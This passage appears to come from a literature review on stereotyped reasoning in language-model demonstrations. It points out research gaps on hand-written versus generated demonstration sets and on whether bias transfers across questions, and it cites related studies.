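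There seems to be no published study that compares how often stereotypes appear in hand-written and generated demonstration sets. No study has tested whether a stereotyped rationale in one demonstration changes the answer to a different question, either. Wu and colleagues passed on stereotyped reasoning only for the same question, and Sivakumar and colleagues used different questions but no reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) examines how social bias in model-written text affects later behaviour, but through fine-tuning rather than demonstrations.
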